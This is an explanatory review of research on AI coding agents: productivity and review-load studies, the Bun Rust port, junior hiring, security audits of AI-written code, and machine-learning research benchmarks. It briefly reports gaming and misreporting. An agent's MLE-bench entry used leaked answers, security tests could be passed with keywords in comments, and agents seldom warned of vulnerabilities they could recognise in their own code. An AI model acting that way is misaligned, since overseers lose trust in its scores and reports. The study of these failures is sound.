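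With this method, the main estimate is that AI multiplied developers' output by 1.46 in April 2026. Output rises by about 12% when a developer starts using AI, and the rest of the gain grows as they use it more. The second part is less certain, because productive developers also generate more AI code.

The method assumes that without AI, the output of both developers would have grown equally. Output was flat before people adopted AI, which supports the assumption. But two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with colleagues who hadn't yet started, give average gains of 14% and 18%, compared with 42% from the study's simplest model. Neither of the lower figures is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think the stricter methods count a company-wide rise in early 2026 as growth that would have happened without AI, when AI caused it. They may be right, but that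 rise is part of what the study is trying to explain, so the size of the gain remains much less certain than its direction.

People don't seem to have split one change into several to meet the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. These checks rule out the crudest ways of gaming the target, but they don't show how much the extra code was worth.

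The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it could be due to chance. METR's first trial, which found a slowdown, also took place in old, large projects. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

He et al. call their estimates an upper bound rather than an industry average because the company they studied was young and keen on AI, had many new repositories, and set no limit on what developers could spend on AI tools. A bank with thirty-year-old systems and a fixed budget should expect smaller effects. Heilman et al., whom they cite, found about 40% more pull requests among 16,223 Microsoft engineers in the weeks when they used AI most heavily.

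### Who reviews the extra code

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times what it had been, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review, and the company turned to AI reviewers for much of the work.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
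| A review in which a person wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

After the target was set, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author. Programmers were writing code faster, and pull requests accumulated at the review stage.

Code quality didn't clearly decline. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as roughly flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality when reviewers have become less demanding. The revert rate is more informative, because developers revert (undo) a change when it turns out to cause trouble. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. But developers rarely revert code that merely makes the next change harder, and some faults may not surface until after the study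 ended. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier number, and new features to 2.1 times. Without records of which bugs were fixed, nobody can tell whether developers were clearing old faults or repairing new AI code.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a milder change in a much larger collection of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but this gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it. Among the group the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

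*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), which shares three authors with the company study, looks for damage that takes longer to appear. It compares open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that adopted it later or never did. Projects that adopted Cursor developed faster in the short term, but their code became more complex in the long term. The comparison projects probably contained some code generated by older AI tools, so the study estimates Cursor's effect beyond that of those tools, which is smaller than the whole effect of AI.

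Complex code slows later work. If an agent adds a third copy of the library's formula for fines, it finishes today's pull request sooner, but the next person who changes the cap has to find all three copies. A monthly count of pull requests reflects the time saved right away, but reflects the time lost only much later. He et al. mention one controlled experiment in which developers who later extended AI-assisted code had no extra difficulty, so whether such code slows work in the long term is still in dispute.

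### From lines of code to products people use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures the output of more than 100,000 GitHub developers at six stages, from lines of code to releases (packaged versions of a program for users). It uses public records and Microsoft's internal data on Copilot. The study matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, because someone who appears not to use AI today may be using it privately.

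The table gives the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a set of related changes that a developer saves together.

| Output | Completion | Completion, model's prediction | Agents that a developer supervises | All tools, including agents that work alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | starting point | +741% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +187% | 3.9 times |
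| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +26% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% | 1.3 times |

The last column is the sum of separate estimates for the three kinds of tool, which come from different groups of developers. No single group increased its commits by 180%. The figures are also averages of each person's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 200. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers increased their commits by 217% and the most active quarter by 62%. Total output therefore grew by less than the headline figure.

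People may adopt a new tool just when they're about to be busy. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no long-run effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, had a 23% effect. Being busy could therefore explain some of the gain from AI, but not most of it.

The gain shrinks at each stage because programmers still have to decide which changes belong together, review them and judge when a product is ready. Demirer and colleagues represent this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with a fixed amount of human work. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor G, the next stage's output grows by

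(0.75 × G^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

They chose the numbers in this formula to fit the results for completion. Doubling the amount of code multiplies the number of changed files by 1.43, and unlimited code multiplies it by only 1.59. Applying the formula at all five steps gives the predictions in the table. On the same assumptions, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%.

The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model has two adjustable numbers and only five results to match. Some of the drop may also come from how output is measured. Agents write wordy code, which inflates line counts, and a release counts the same whether it has one new feature or ten. The model underestimates the effect of agents at the middle stages, probably because they help with commits and pull requests as well as writing code. The bottleneck can therefore move as tools take over later stages.

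Releases rose 29% among Claude Code users but hardly rose among users of Codex or Copilot's supervised agent. This gap may be due to differences between the people who chose Claude Code and those who chose the other tools.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the growth of these gains over time mainly to better models. Early Claude Code users' commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, while people who started using code completion in 2022, when the model behind it wasn't changing, showed no such growth. But the Claude Code users had also gained months of practice by then. When He and colleagues tried to separate the effects of practice and better models in their company's data, they couldn't. They added a fake model release in August 2025 to their analysis, and it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

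More new software is reaching app stores. Developers published between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Android apps rose from about 42,000 a month in January 2025 to about 60,000, after years of decline. New Chrome browser extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000.

Demirer and colleagues found no increase in the total use of each month's new apps, measured by downloads over each app's first three months, or by user ratings for iPhone apps. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may have no more time than before to find and try them. The data don't show which explanation is right. They also leave out software that companies write for their own use, including most of the code that AI companies write to train models.

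### How much public code AI writes

Researchers can estimate AI's share of code by training a classifier, a program that distinguishes AI-written from human-written code by its style. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, applied one to more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this raised developers' quarterly output by 3.6%. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* dates the 29% estimate to the end of 2024, before most programmers had used an agent. Less experienced programmers used AI most, but the gains in output went to experienced ones.

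Classifiers can miss AI-written code and mistake human code for AI's, and these errors don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose AI wrote 10% of some code, and a classifier recognises 90% of that but also labels 5% of the human code as AI-written. It then labels 13.5% of all the code as AI-written, 9% correctly and 4.5% wrongly. New models and changing human habits can shift both error rates.

The other way is to look for traces that agents leave, such as a line in a commit naming Claude Code as co-author. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) first estimated that 16 to 23% of GitHub projects had adopted agents. The later version, *Agentic Much* (2026), covers 128,018 projects and puts the share at 22 to 29% on 21 February 2026. Counting traces rarely mislabels human work as AI work, but it misses AI code that developers commit under their own names, and code completion usually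 leaves no trace. Demirer and colleagues checked one such method against GitHub's internal records and found that it had identified only 24% of the people using agents that work alone, though it captured most of the agent use by the people it did identify.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Daniotti and colleagues | New Python functions in the US, end of 2024, by classifier | 29% |
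| *Agentic Much* | GitHub projects that had adopted agents, February 2026 | 22–29% |
| *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* | Merged pull requests with traces of AI, end of the study | 17% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Public commits that name Claude Code, early 2026 | over 5% |
| He and colleagues | Pull requests that one company labelled as AI-written, April 2026 | about 90% |

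These figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. A project in which an agent made one commit out of a thousand counts fully towards the second row and hardly at all towards the fourth. The shares that Google and Anthropic publish about their own code also differ, because they describe private repositories at companies that sell AI.

### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, began writing it in 2021 in the programming language Zig. By 2026 he was tired of worrying about crashes, many of them caused by mistakes in handling memory. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the code can run. Porting Bun to Rust meant rewriting 535,496 lines of code while keeping the program's behaviour the same.

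Sumner thought rewriting Bun in Rust by hand would take a small team a full year, which may have been optimistic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that rewrites usually overrun because other programmers keep adding features to the old version that the new one also needs, so a nine-month plan can easily take two years.

Porting Bun to Rust with Claude took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, according to *The Rustification of Bun*, a forum post. Sumner supervised about 50 automated workflows, which produced more than a million lines of Rust. Ports are usually delayed because the old version keeps changing, but Bun could hardly change in 11 days. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, points to the trial runs before the main job and to the "adversarial review", in which reviewers tried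 to find faults in the new code.

A port is unusually easy to check because the old version already defines what the new one should do. Bun's existing tests could show whether the Rust version behaved the same way, and on 9 May it passed 99.8% of them, according to devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust*. The Rust compiler provided another automatic check. Most programming starts with a vague request and no complete set of tests, so the port is weak evidence about how much AI speeds up ordinary programming.

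In May, Sumner still saw "a very high chance" that he would throw the code away, but Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since 17 June. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that Claude Code starts 10% faster on Linux and that hardly anyone noticed the switch. Willison inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun newer than any regular release. As of 19 July, other Bun users could get the Rust version only as a preview.

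Claude Code has so many users that its quiet switch to the port is better evidence than the test score, though it may use only some of Bun's features. Sumner also discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works there, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the port. The 11 days don't include the time needed to maintain a million lines of code that no person wrote.

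### Jobs for young programmers

If AI does the simpler programming, companies may hire fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for signs of this in payroll records from ADP covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could affect, and found no widespread job losses across the economy.

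Employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen about 11% since November 2022 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, while it has grown about 10% in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. It comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

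The 19% covers all highly exposed occupations, not just programming. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap when they leave out technology companies and computer occupations, so programmers aren't the main reason for the 19% figure.

Harvard economist David Deming suspects that remote work, rather than AI, explains the fall in junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), he says that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT's release. The New York Fed found that AI didn't explain the rise in unemployment among young workers. It also found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, perhaps because beginners are harder to train at a distance. Programming is easy to do remotely and highly exposed to AI, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap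 remains after they adjust for remote work. Remote work also doesn't readily explain why the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

Evidence on graduates as a whole suggests that AI is not the cause of their rising unemployment. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) reports that unemployment has risen over the last three years among young people with and without degrees, although graduates are far more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* adds that graduates were losing ground to other workers well before AI spread. In September 2023, only 3.7% of American firms reported using it.

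These findings count against AI as the main cause of graduate unemployment, but AI could still have a smaller effect in particular occupations. A weak job market can hurt all young people while AI further reduces openings for junior programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring have also become more sensitive to the choice of method.

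## Audits of AI-written code for bugs and security holes

A security hole, or vulnerability, is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner didn't intend, such as reveal other people's data. Ordinary unit tests usually miss such flaws because the program still works when used as intended. Flaws that nobody has noticed also don't appear in work records, such as the revert rates that He and colleagues counted. Auditors look for vulnerabilities by reading the code, scanning it for known patterns, or running the program on hostile input.

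### Copilot in 2021

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) were the first to systematically check the security of GitHub Copilot's code. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, most of them ones where a careless programmer might introduce a particular well-known flaw, and requested up to 25 completions of each. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting usable programs were vulnerable. In the main experiment, Copilot's top suggestion had the flaw in 24 of 54 cases.

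One of the best-known flaws is SQL injection. (SQL is a language for giving commands to databases.) Suppose the library's website looks up a reader's loans by the email address that a visitor types into a form. An unsafe completion glues the typed text into the command:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM loans WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
```

The database can't tell where the programmer's command ends and the visitor's text begins, so a malicious visitor could change the command and see other readers' records. The safe form sends the command and the text separately:

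```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM loans WHERE email = %s", (email,))
```

The database now treats the text only as an email address. Both versions return the same loans for an honest visitor, so a test with a normal address passes with either version.

Pearce and colleagues varied the prompt for one task. With the original prompt, 6 of 25 completions were vulnerable, compared with none of 18 when they added a safe database function elsewhere in the file and 17 of 18 when they added an unsafe one. Chen and colleagues had similarly found that Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs.

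The team chose tasks that invite mistakes, so the 40% doesn't estimate how much of Copilot's ordinary output was insecure. They also checked each program for only one flaw and didn't check whether the program worked. A 2023 replication found that the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from about 37% to 27%, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024).

### Programmers with and without an assistant

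Copilot's users can reject or repair bad suggestions, so Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) tested whether people who use an AI assistant end up with less secure programs. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, they gave 47 people, two thirds of them undergraduates, five short security-related tasks. They randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant based on Codex and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the internet.

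| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

The fifth task, in C, had mixed results. On all five tasks, people with the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than people without it rated theirs. Those who trusted the assistant most tended to have less secure answers.

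The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and adjusted for people's backgrounds, the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). One of their most striking results also looks doubtful. According to the paper's text, 36% of the people with the assistant wrote database code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the others. But the paper's results table gives 21% for the others, and only that figure fits the other numbers for the task. With 21%, the difference could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.3).

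*Using AI Assistants in Software Development* reports that Sandoval and colleagues ran a similar experiment in C and found only 10% more security bugs with an assistant. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) says their conclusions partly conflict with those of Perry and colleagues. The choice of programming language may explain some of the conflict, since Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm in C. Both experiments tested assistants far weaker than current agents.

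### Packages that don't exist

Programmers also depend on packages, ready-made code downloaded from public registries. Models sometimes write code that calls for nonexistent packages. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) also counts a package as invented if someone first registered it after the model's training data ended, because the model can't have learned about it.

If a model invents a package name, the only result is usually an error when a programmer tries to install the package. But anyone can publish on package registries, so an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. The installation then succeeds, and the code enters the software supply chain, which is all the outside code that a program relies on. *PackMonitor* (2026) warns that attackers could target the names that models invent most often. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* mentions a security researcher,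 Lanyado, who found that developers do install such packages once they exist.

Spracklen and colleagues did one of the founding studies of invented package names in 2024. According to *PackMonitor*, they tested 16 models and collected more than a million package recommendations. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) notes that the rate of invented names depended on the model, its size and the programming language.

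*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that eight models invented an average of 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended. The figure would have been 32.3% if the researchers had counted modules that come with Python as invented because they aren't on the package registry. Giving the models relevant reference material lowered the rate to 11.5%. Some of the models have under two billion parameters, and one of those invented nearly half the packages it recommended, so the rate for leading models is probably lower than the average.

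A coding agent that gets a package name wrong can notice the failed installation and correct the name. But if somebody has already registered the wrong name, the agent gets no error message, so it is least likely to catch the mistake in this more dangerous case.

### Agents on whole projects

Audits since 2025 have mostly used two sets of tests, one to check whether the code works and one to check whether it withstands particular attacks. *BaxBench* (2025) had 11 models write the server side of small web applications, in 392 tasks that combined 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. Even the leading models rarely wrote code that was both correct and secure.

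Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested coding agents on existing open-source Python projects. ("Vibe coding" means describing what one wants and accepting the code with little review.) They collected fixes for real vulnerabilities in these projects, went back to the version before each fix, and removed the flawed feature. The agent then had to write the feature again from a description that didn't mention the flaw. Claude 4 Sonnet, in the SWE-agent harness, wrote working code for 57.0% of the 186 tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8% of them.

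An AI agent's version of a Django function that checks passwords had a security hole. The secure version deliberately takes about the same time whether or not an account has a usable password. The agent's version returned immediately in some cases, so an outsider could use the difference in timing to work out which usernames exist. The ordinary tests passed because the function still accepted correct passwords and rejected wrong ones.

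Newer models do better on the same tasks. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, running in the OpenCode harness, wrote working code for 93.0% of them and code that was both working and secure for 28.5%. The first share has risen by 36 percentage points and the second by 17.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent audit. It turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks in seven languages. Each vulnerability had three versions, in which the agent had to write a function, a whole file, or a larger part of the project. Six agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, avoided the vulnerability in all three versions for only about 12% of the vulnerabilities.

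Wu and colleagues put more care into their tests than many benchmark makers do. Some of the security tests they inherited searched the code for particular words, so a solution could pass by including those words in a comment. Security experts rewrote the tests to attack the running program. To check the new tests, the team pasted the text of each fix into the vulnerable code as comments and confirmed that the code still failed.

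The agents' results depended heavily on the kind of flaw. They wrote working, secure code in 34% of attempts when the risk was a memory error, which a programmer can prevent with a check at that point in the code. The figure was 24% for injection flaws and under 1% when the program had to withhold sensitive information. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents avoid the flaws that good coding habits prevent, but don't account for how people will use and attack the finished program. That is plausible, though the lowest scores may partly reflect the task descriptions, since a human contractor who isn't told which data are confidential might reveal them too.

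A simple reminder helped a lot. Wu and colleagues repeated the test with four of the agents and added one sentence asking for secure code:

| Agent's model | Works and is secure, no reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For the first three, much of the original failure evidently came from not applying skills they had. The share of code that worked barely changed. Zhao and colleagues had less success with Claude 4 Sonnet. With a general reminder, 11.8% of its solutions were secure. Naming the exact type of flaw to avoid raised that only to 15.1%, and slightly fewer solutions worked.

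Several members of Wu's team work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and task descriptions used to evaluate it and the other models. It ranked in the middle, so there is no obvious sign that this helped it.

### Existing flaws as templates

Agents spend much of their time reading the code around a task, which can lead them to copy its flaws. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), using 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects. For each task, they removed a piece of code where a memory error had once occurred and asked agents to write it again. Each task had two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was safe.

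The five agents, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed the security check 35 percentage points less often on average when the similar code was unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 91% to 42%. Telling the agents to follow the project's style widened the gap, while warning them not to copy bugs only narrowed it. Passing meant only that the program compiled and didn't crash on one input known to trigger the original error, so solutions that passed may have had other faults.

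The effect was much smaller when agents wrote new web applications alongside unrelated ones. Unsafe neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct, secure solutions by 3.4 percentage points, and safe ones raised it by 4.4. The model presumably relies more on existing code when it has to fit new code into it. Sun and colleagues worry that each copied flaw becomes another example for the next agent to follow. They tested only one step of this process, so how quickly flaws would build up in a real project is unknown.

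### The missing human baseline

None of these percentages shows that agents write less secure code than people do. Zhao and colleagues chose features that human developers had first written with a vulnerability, so the original human code would score 0% on the study's security tests. Wu and colleagues also started from real flaws and, for most of their tasks, picked the hardest candidates they could find. In a fair comparison, programmers new to the projects would do the same tasks under the same conditions.

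Human-written code also has plenty of flaws. Perry and colleagues cite a study that found vulnerabilities in 95% of Android apps because developers had misused encryption functions. That figure can't be compared with the agents' failure rates, because an app contains far more code than a single task and so has many more places for a flaw.

The experiments by Perry and Sandoval included a human comparison group, but they tested small tasks and old tools. The present evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that agents often write insecure code when a task has a known security pitfall and nobody mentions security. It doesn't establish how often they do so in everyday work, or whether an average programmer would do better.

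Security depends on how much code a company merges as well as how often that code has vulnerabilities. If AI-written code is as safe as code written by people but the company merges twice as many changes, it also merges twice as many vulnerabilities, unless reviewers catch more of them.

### Models that find and repair flaws

Models that write code can also look for flaws in it and repair them. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023), an early example, scanned Copilot's code in public projects and then used Copilot Chat to fix some of the weaknesses found.

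*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* presents FALCON, a tool that has the model attack new code before the harness accepts a change. If an attack succeeds, the agent gets a record of what happened and tries to fix the code, for up to five rounds. This raised the share of secure solutions in every reported combination of model and harness, with little effect on whether the code worked.

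Sun and colleagues found that agents often know enough to spot their own mistakes. They asked three agents whether code the agents had just written contained any bugs. When the code contained a vulnerability, the agents identified it 69.9% of the time on average. Yet when they first handed over their work, none of the five agents studied warned of the vulnerability in more than 11.8% of cases. A separate review after the code is finished could therefore catch many flaws that the agent would otherwise not report.

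But Sun and colleagues didn't ask the same question about secure code, so the 69.9% doesn't show how many false alarms such a review would raise. False alarms matter because a reviewer that flagged every change would catch all the real problems but wouldn't help anyone tell secure code from insecure code.

Using a different model as the reviewer might help, because different models miss different flaws. In Wu and colleagues' audit, at least one of the six agents wrote working, secure code for 44.0% of the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best agent alone. A company choosing among the six agents' solutions could do no better than 44.0%, and to reach that it would have to recognise the secure solutions without the benchmark's hidden tests.

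## Tests of AI systems on machine-learning research tasks

A model that fixes bugs well may still be poor at improving another model. To test whether it can do the latter, researchers choose machine-learning tasks that a computer can score. They fix the goal, the data, the time limit and the scoring method in advance. They usually compare the agent's results with those of people who did similar work.

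Suppose a library wants to predict which books readers will return late. A researcher could give an agent 90% of the past loans, hold back the other 10%, and count how often the agent predicts the held-back loans correctly. The score is clear and easy to compute. But somebody has already decided that late returns are worth predicting, collected the records and chosen the measure of success.

### Kaggle competitions

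Kaggle is a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given problem. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) turns 75 past Kaggle competitions into tests for AI agents. Kaggle often keeps the answers to its test data secret even after a competition ends, and in those cases the team made a new test set, usually by holding back 10% of the public training data. An agent gets the competition's description and data, and has 24 hours and one graphics chip to produce a file of predictions. It must train a model to make the predictions, because it might otherwise recall the answers from its own training.

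The team then compares the agent's score with the human leaderboard and awards medals by Kaggle's rules. An agent wins a medal if it places in the top 10% of a competition with at least 1,000 teams, or in the top 40% of one with fewer than 250. The main result is the percentage of attempts that win any medal.

OpenAI's o1-preview did best at first, winning medals in 16.9% of attempts with AIDE, a harness built for Kaggle competitions. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE but only 0.8% with MLAB, a general-purpose harness in which it tended to stop early, sometimes after a few minutes. The comparison with people somewhat favours the agents, because they can use techniques invented after some of the competitions took place.

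Scores have since risen a long way. The leaderboard on OpenAI's *MLE-Bench* page, as of April 2026, includes these entries:

| Agent | Model | Date | Attempts with a medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | October 2024 | 17.1% |
| R&D-Agent | o1-preview | May 2025 | 22.4% |
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | September 2025 | 35.1% |
| Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 43.6% |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | December 2025 | 59.6% |
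| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 61.3% |
| Disarray | Four models together | February 2026 | 77.8% |

Famou-Agent gained 16 points in under three months while still using Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a good part of the rise comes from better harnesses. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) reports an even larger gain on the 22 easiest competitions. Its agent, HASTE, won medals in 40.9% of them on a first pass and in 77.3% after building up a store of reusable skills. The higher score isn't comparable with that of an agent that starts without stored skills.

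Disarray's entry has a warning that the agent used leaked answers. In one competition, contestants predict which online requests for a free pizza succeeded, but the data include the giver's username, which reveals the answer. OpenAI lists four competitions with such leaks and has postponed fixing them to avoid invalidating earlier entries. Even if leaks explain Disarray's medals in all four, counting them as failures would lower its score by only about five points. There may be other, undiscovered leaks.

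Medals are also a noisy measure. *MLE-World* (2026) compares several versions of the AIDE agent on 17 competitions, with three attempts at each. One competition accounted for 17 of the 31 gold medals, and nine produced no medals of any kind. The basic version of AIDE won six gold medals and a version called Fusion won three (11.8% and 5.9% of attempts), but Fusion submitted valid predictions more often and ranked about ten percentiles higher on average.

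Success on Kaggle problems also doesn't carry over to every specialised field. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models on medical-imaging challenges. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile against human experts. The agents lacked both knowledge of the field and engineering skill.

### Replicating research papers

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can set up research experiments and get them to work, whereas a Kaggle contestant needs only good predictions. Agents are asked to replicate 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference. The agent reads the paper and writes all the code for its experiments without using the original authors' code. The testers then run the agent's program on a fresh machine, so the agent can't simply print numbers copied from the paper.

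For each paper, the team spent several weeks working with one of its authors on a rubric, a marking scheme that the agent doesn't see. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 requirements. Each requirement covers whether the right code exists, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper's. The requirements form a tree, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the branches below it.

Suppose a paper has a main experiment with weight 3 and a smaller one with weight 1. The main experiment has three equally weighted requirements: writing the code, running it, and matching the paper's results. An agent that meets only the first two scores two thirds on that experiment. If it never attempts the smaller one, its total score is 3/4 × 2/3, or 50%, even though it hasn't replicated any results. Partial credit makes it possible to measure gradual progress, but it also makes a score of 50% easy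 to misread.

Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so the team used OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, at about $66 per attempt. Its grades agreed fairly well with human experts' grades (an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect).

The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were working towards doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of their three attempts, while o1 scored 26.6%. Starace and colleagues also offer a cheaper version that marks only the code, without running it. o1 scored 43.4% on this version, but scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated, so plausible code was a poor guide to whether an experiment would work.

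Those results are from April 2025 and are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. In another test, CORE-Bench, agents are given a paper's code and data and must rerun the code to reproduce the published results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success on CORE-Bench rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Rerunning existing code is much easier than writing it from a paper, so PaperBench scores may not have risen as fast.

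### Fast code for AI chips

The graphics chips that train AI models run small programs called kernels, which carry out operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A faster kernel lets a company do the same training with less chip time. Few people can write good kernels. After Nvidia released its Hopper chips, it took two years to adapt one important kernel, FlashAttention, to them.

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, gave models 250 pieces of working code written with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and had them write faster replacements. A hundred of the tasks involve one operation, a hundred a short sequence of operations, and fifty a whole model. The team ran each replacement on five random inputs to check that its output matched the original's, then timed both. The score is

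fast_p = (tasks with correct code that is more than p times as fast) / (all tasks)

If 60 of 100 replacements are correct, and 15 of those 60 are faster than the original, including 4 that are more than twice as fast, then fast_0 is 60%, fast_1 is 15% and fast_2 is 4%.

On a first attempt, even the best models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks. Letting them see error messages and timings over several rounds raised the share from 12% to 43% for single operations and from 36% to 72% for sequences of operations, but only from 12% to 18% for whole models.

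"Faster than PyTorch" can mean faster than PyTorch with or without compilation. PyTorch normally runs operations one by one, but it can also compile a program first, which merges steps automatically. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) argues that a model's kernel is useful only if it beats the compiled version, since compiling takes a programmer almost no effort. It found that models rarely beat the compiled version when arithmetic limits speed. When moving data to and from memory is the limit, they can beat the uncompiled version by merging steps.

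It also cites several studies that found weaknesses in KernelBench's correctness checks. The checks use five random inputs, which may all miss a case where a kernel gives wrong answers, and skipping awkward cases is an easy way to make code faster. As of July 2026, models could speed up some AI code, but a high KernelBench score wasn't good evidence that they could replace the specialists who write kernels.

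### RE-Bench and the two-hour lead

MLE-bench compares agents with people who entered a contest years ago under other conditions. In 2024, METR gave agents and human experts the same tasks in RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark). It has seven environments, each with a problem, starting code and a way to score the result. For example, Scaling Law Experiment involves predicting the results of large training runs from small ones, and Optimize LLM Foundry involves making a training program faster. According to *RE-Bench*, a page on the benchmark-tracking site CodeSOTA, the tasks last up to eight hours and have continuous scores, so an excellent solution earns more than a mediocre one.

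The best agents outscored the experts when both had two hours, but the experts overtook them when given more time. According to CodeSOTA, the agents of late 2024 levelled off after about two hours, while the experts kept improving.

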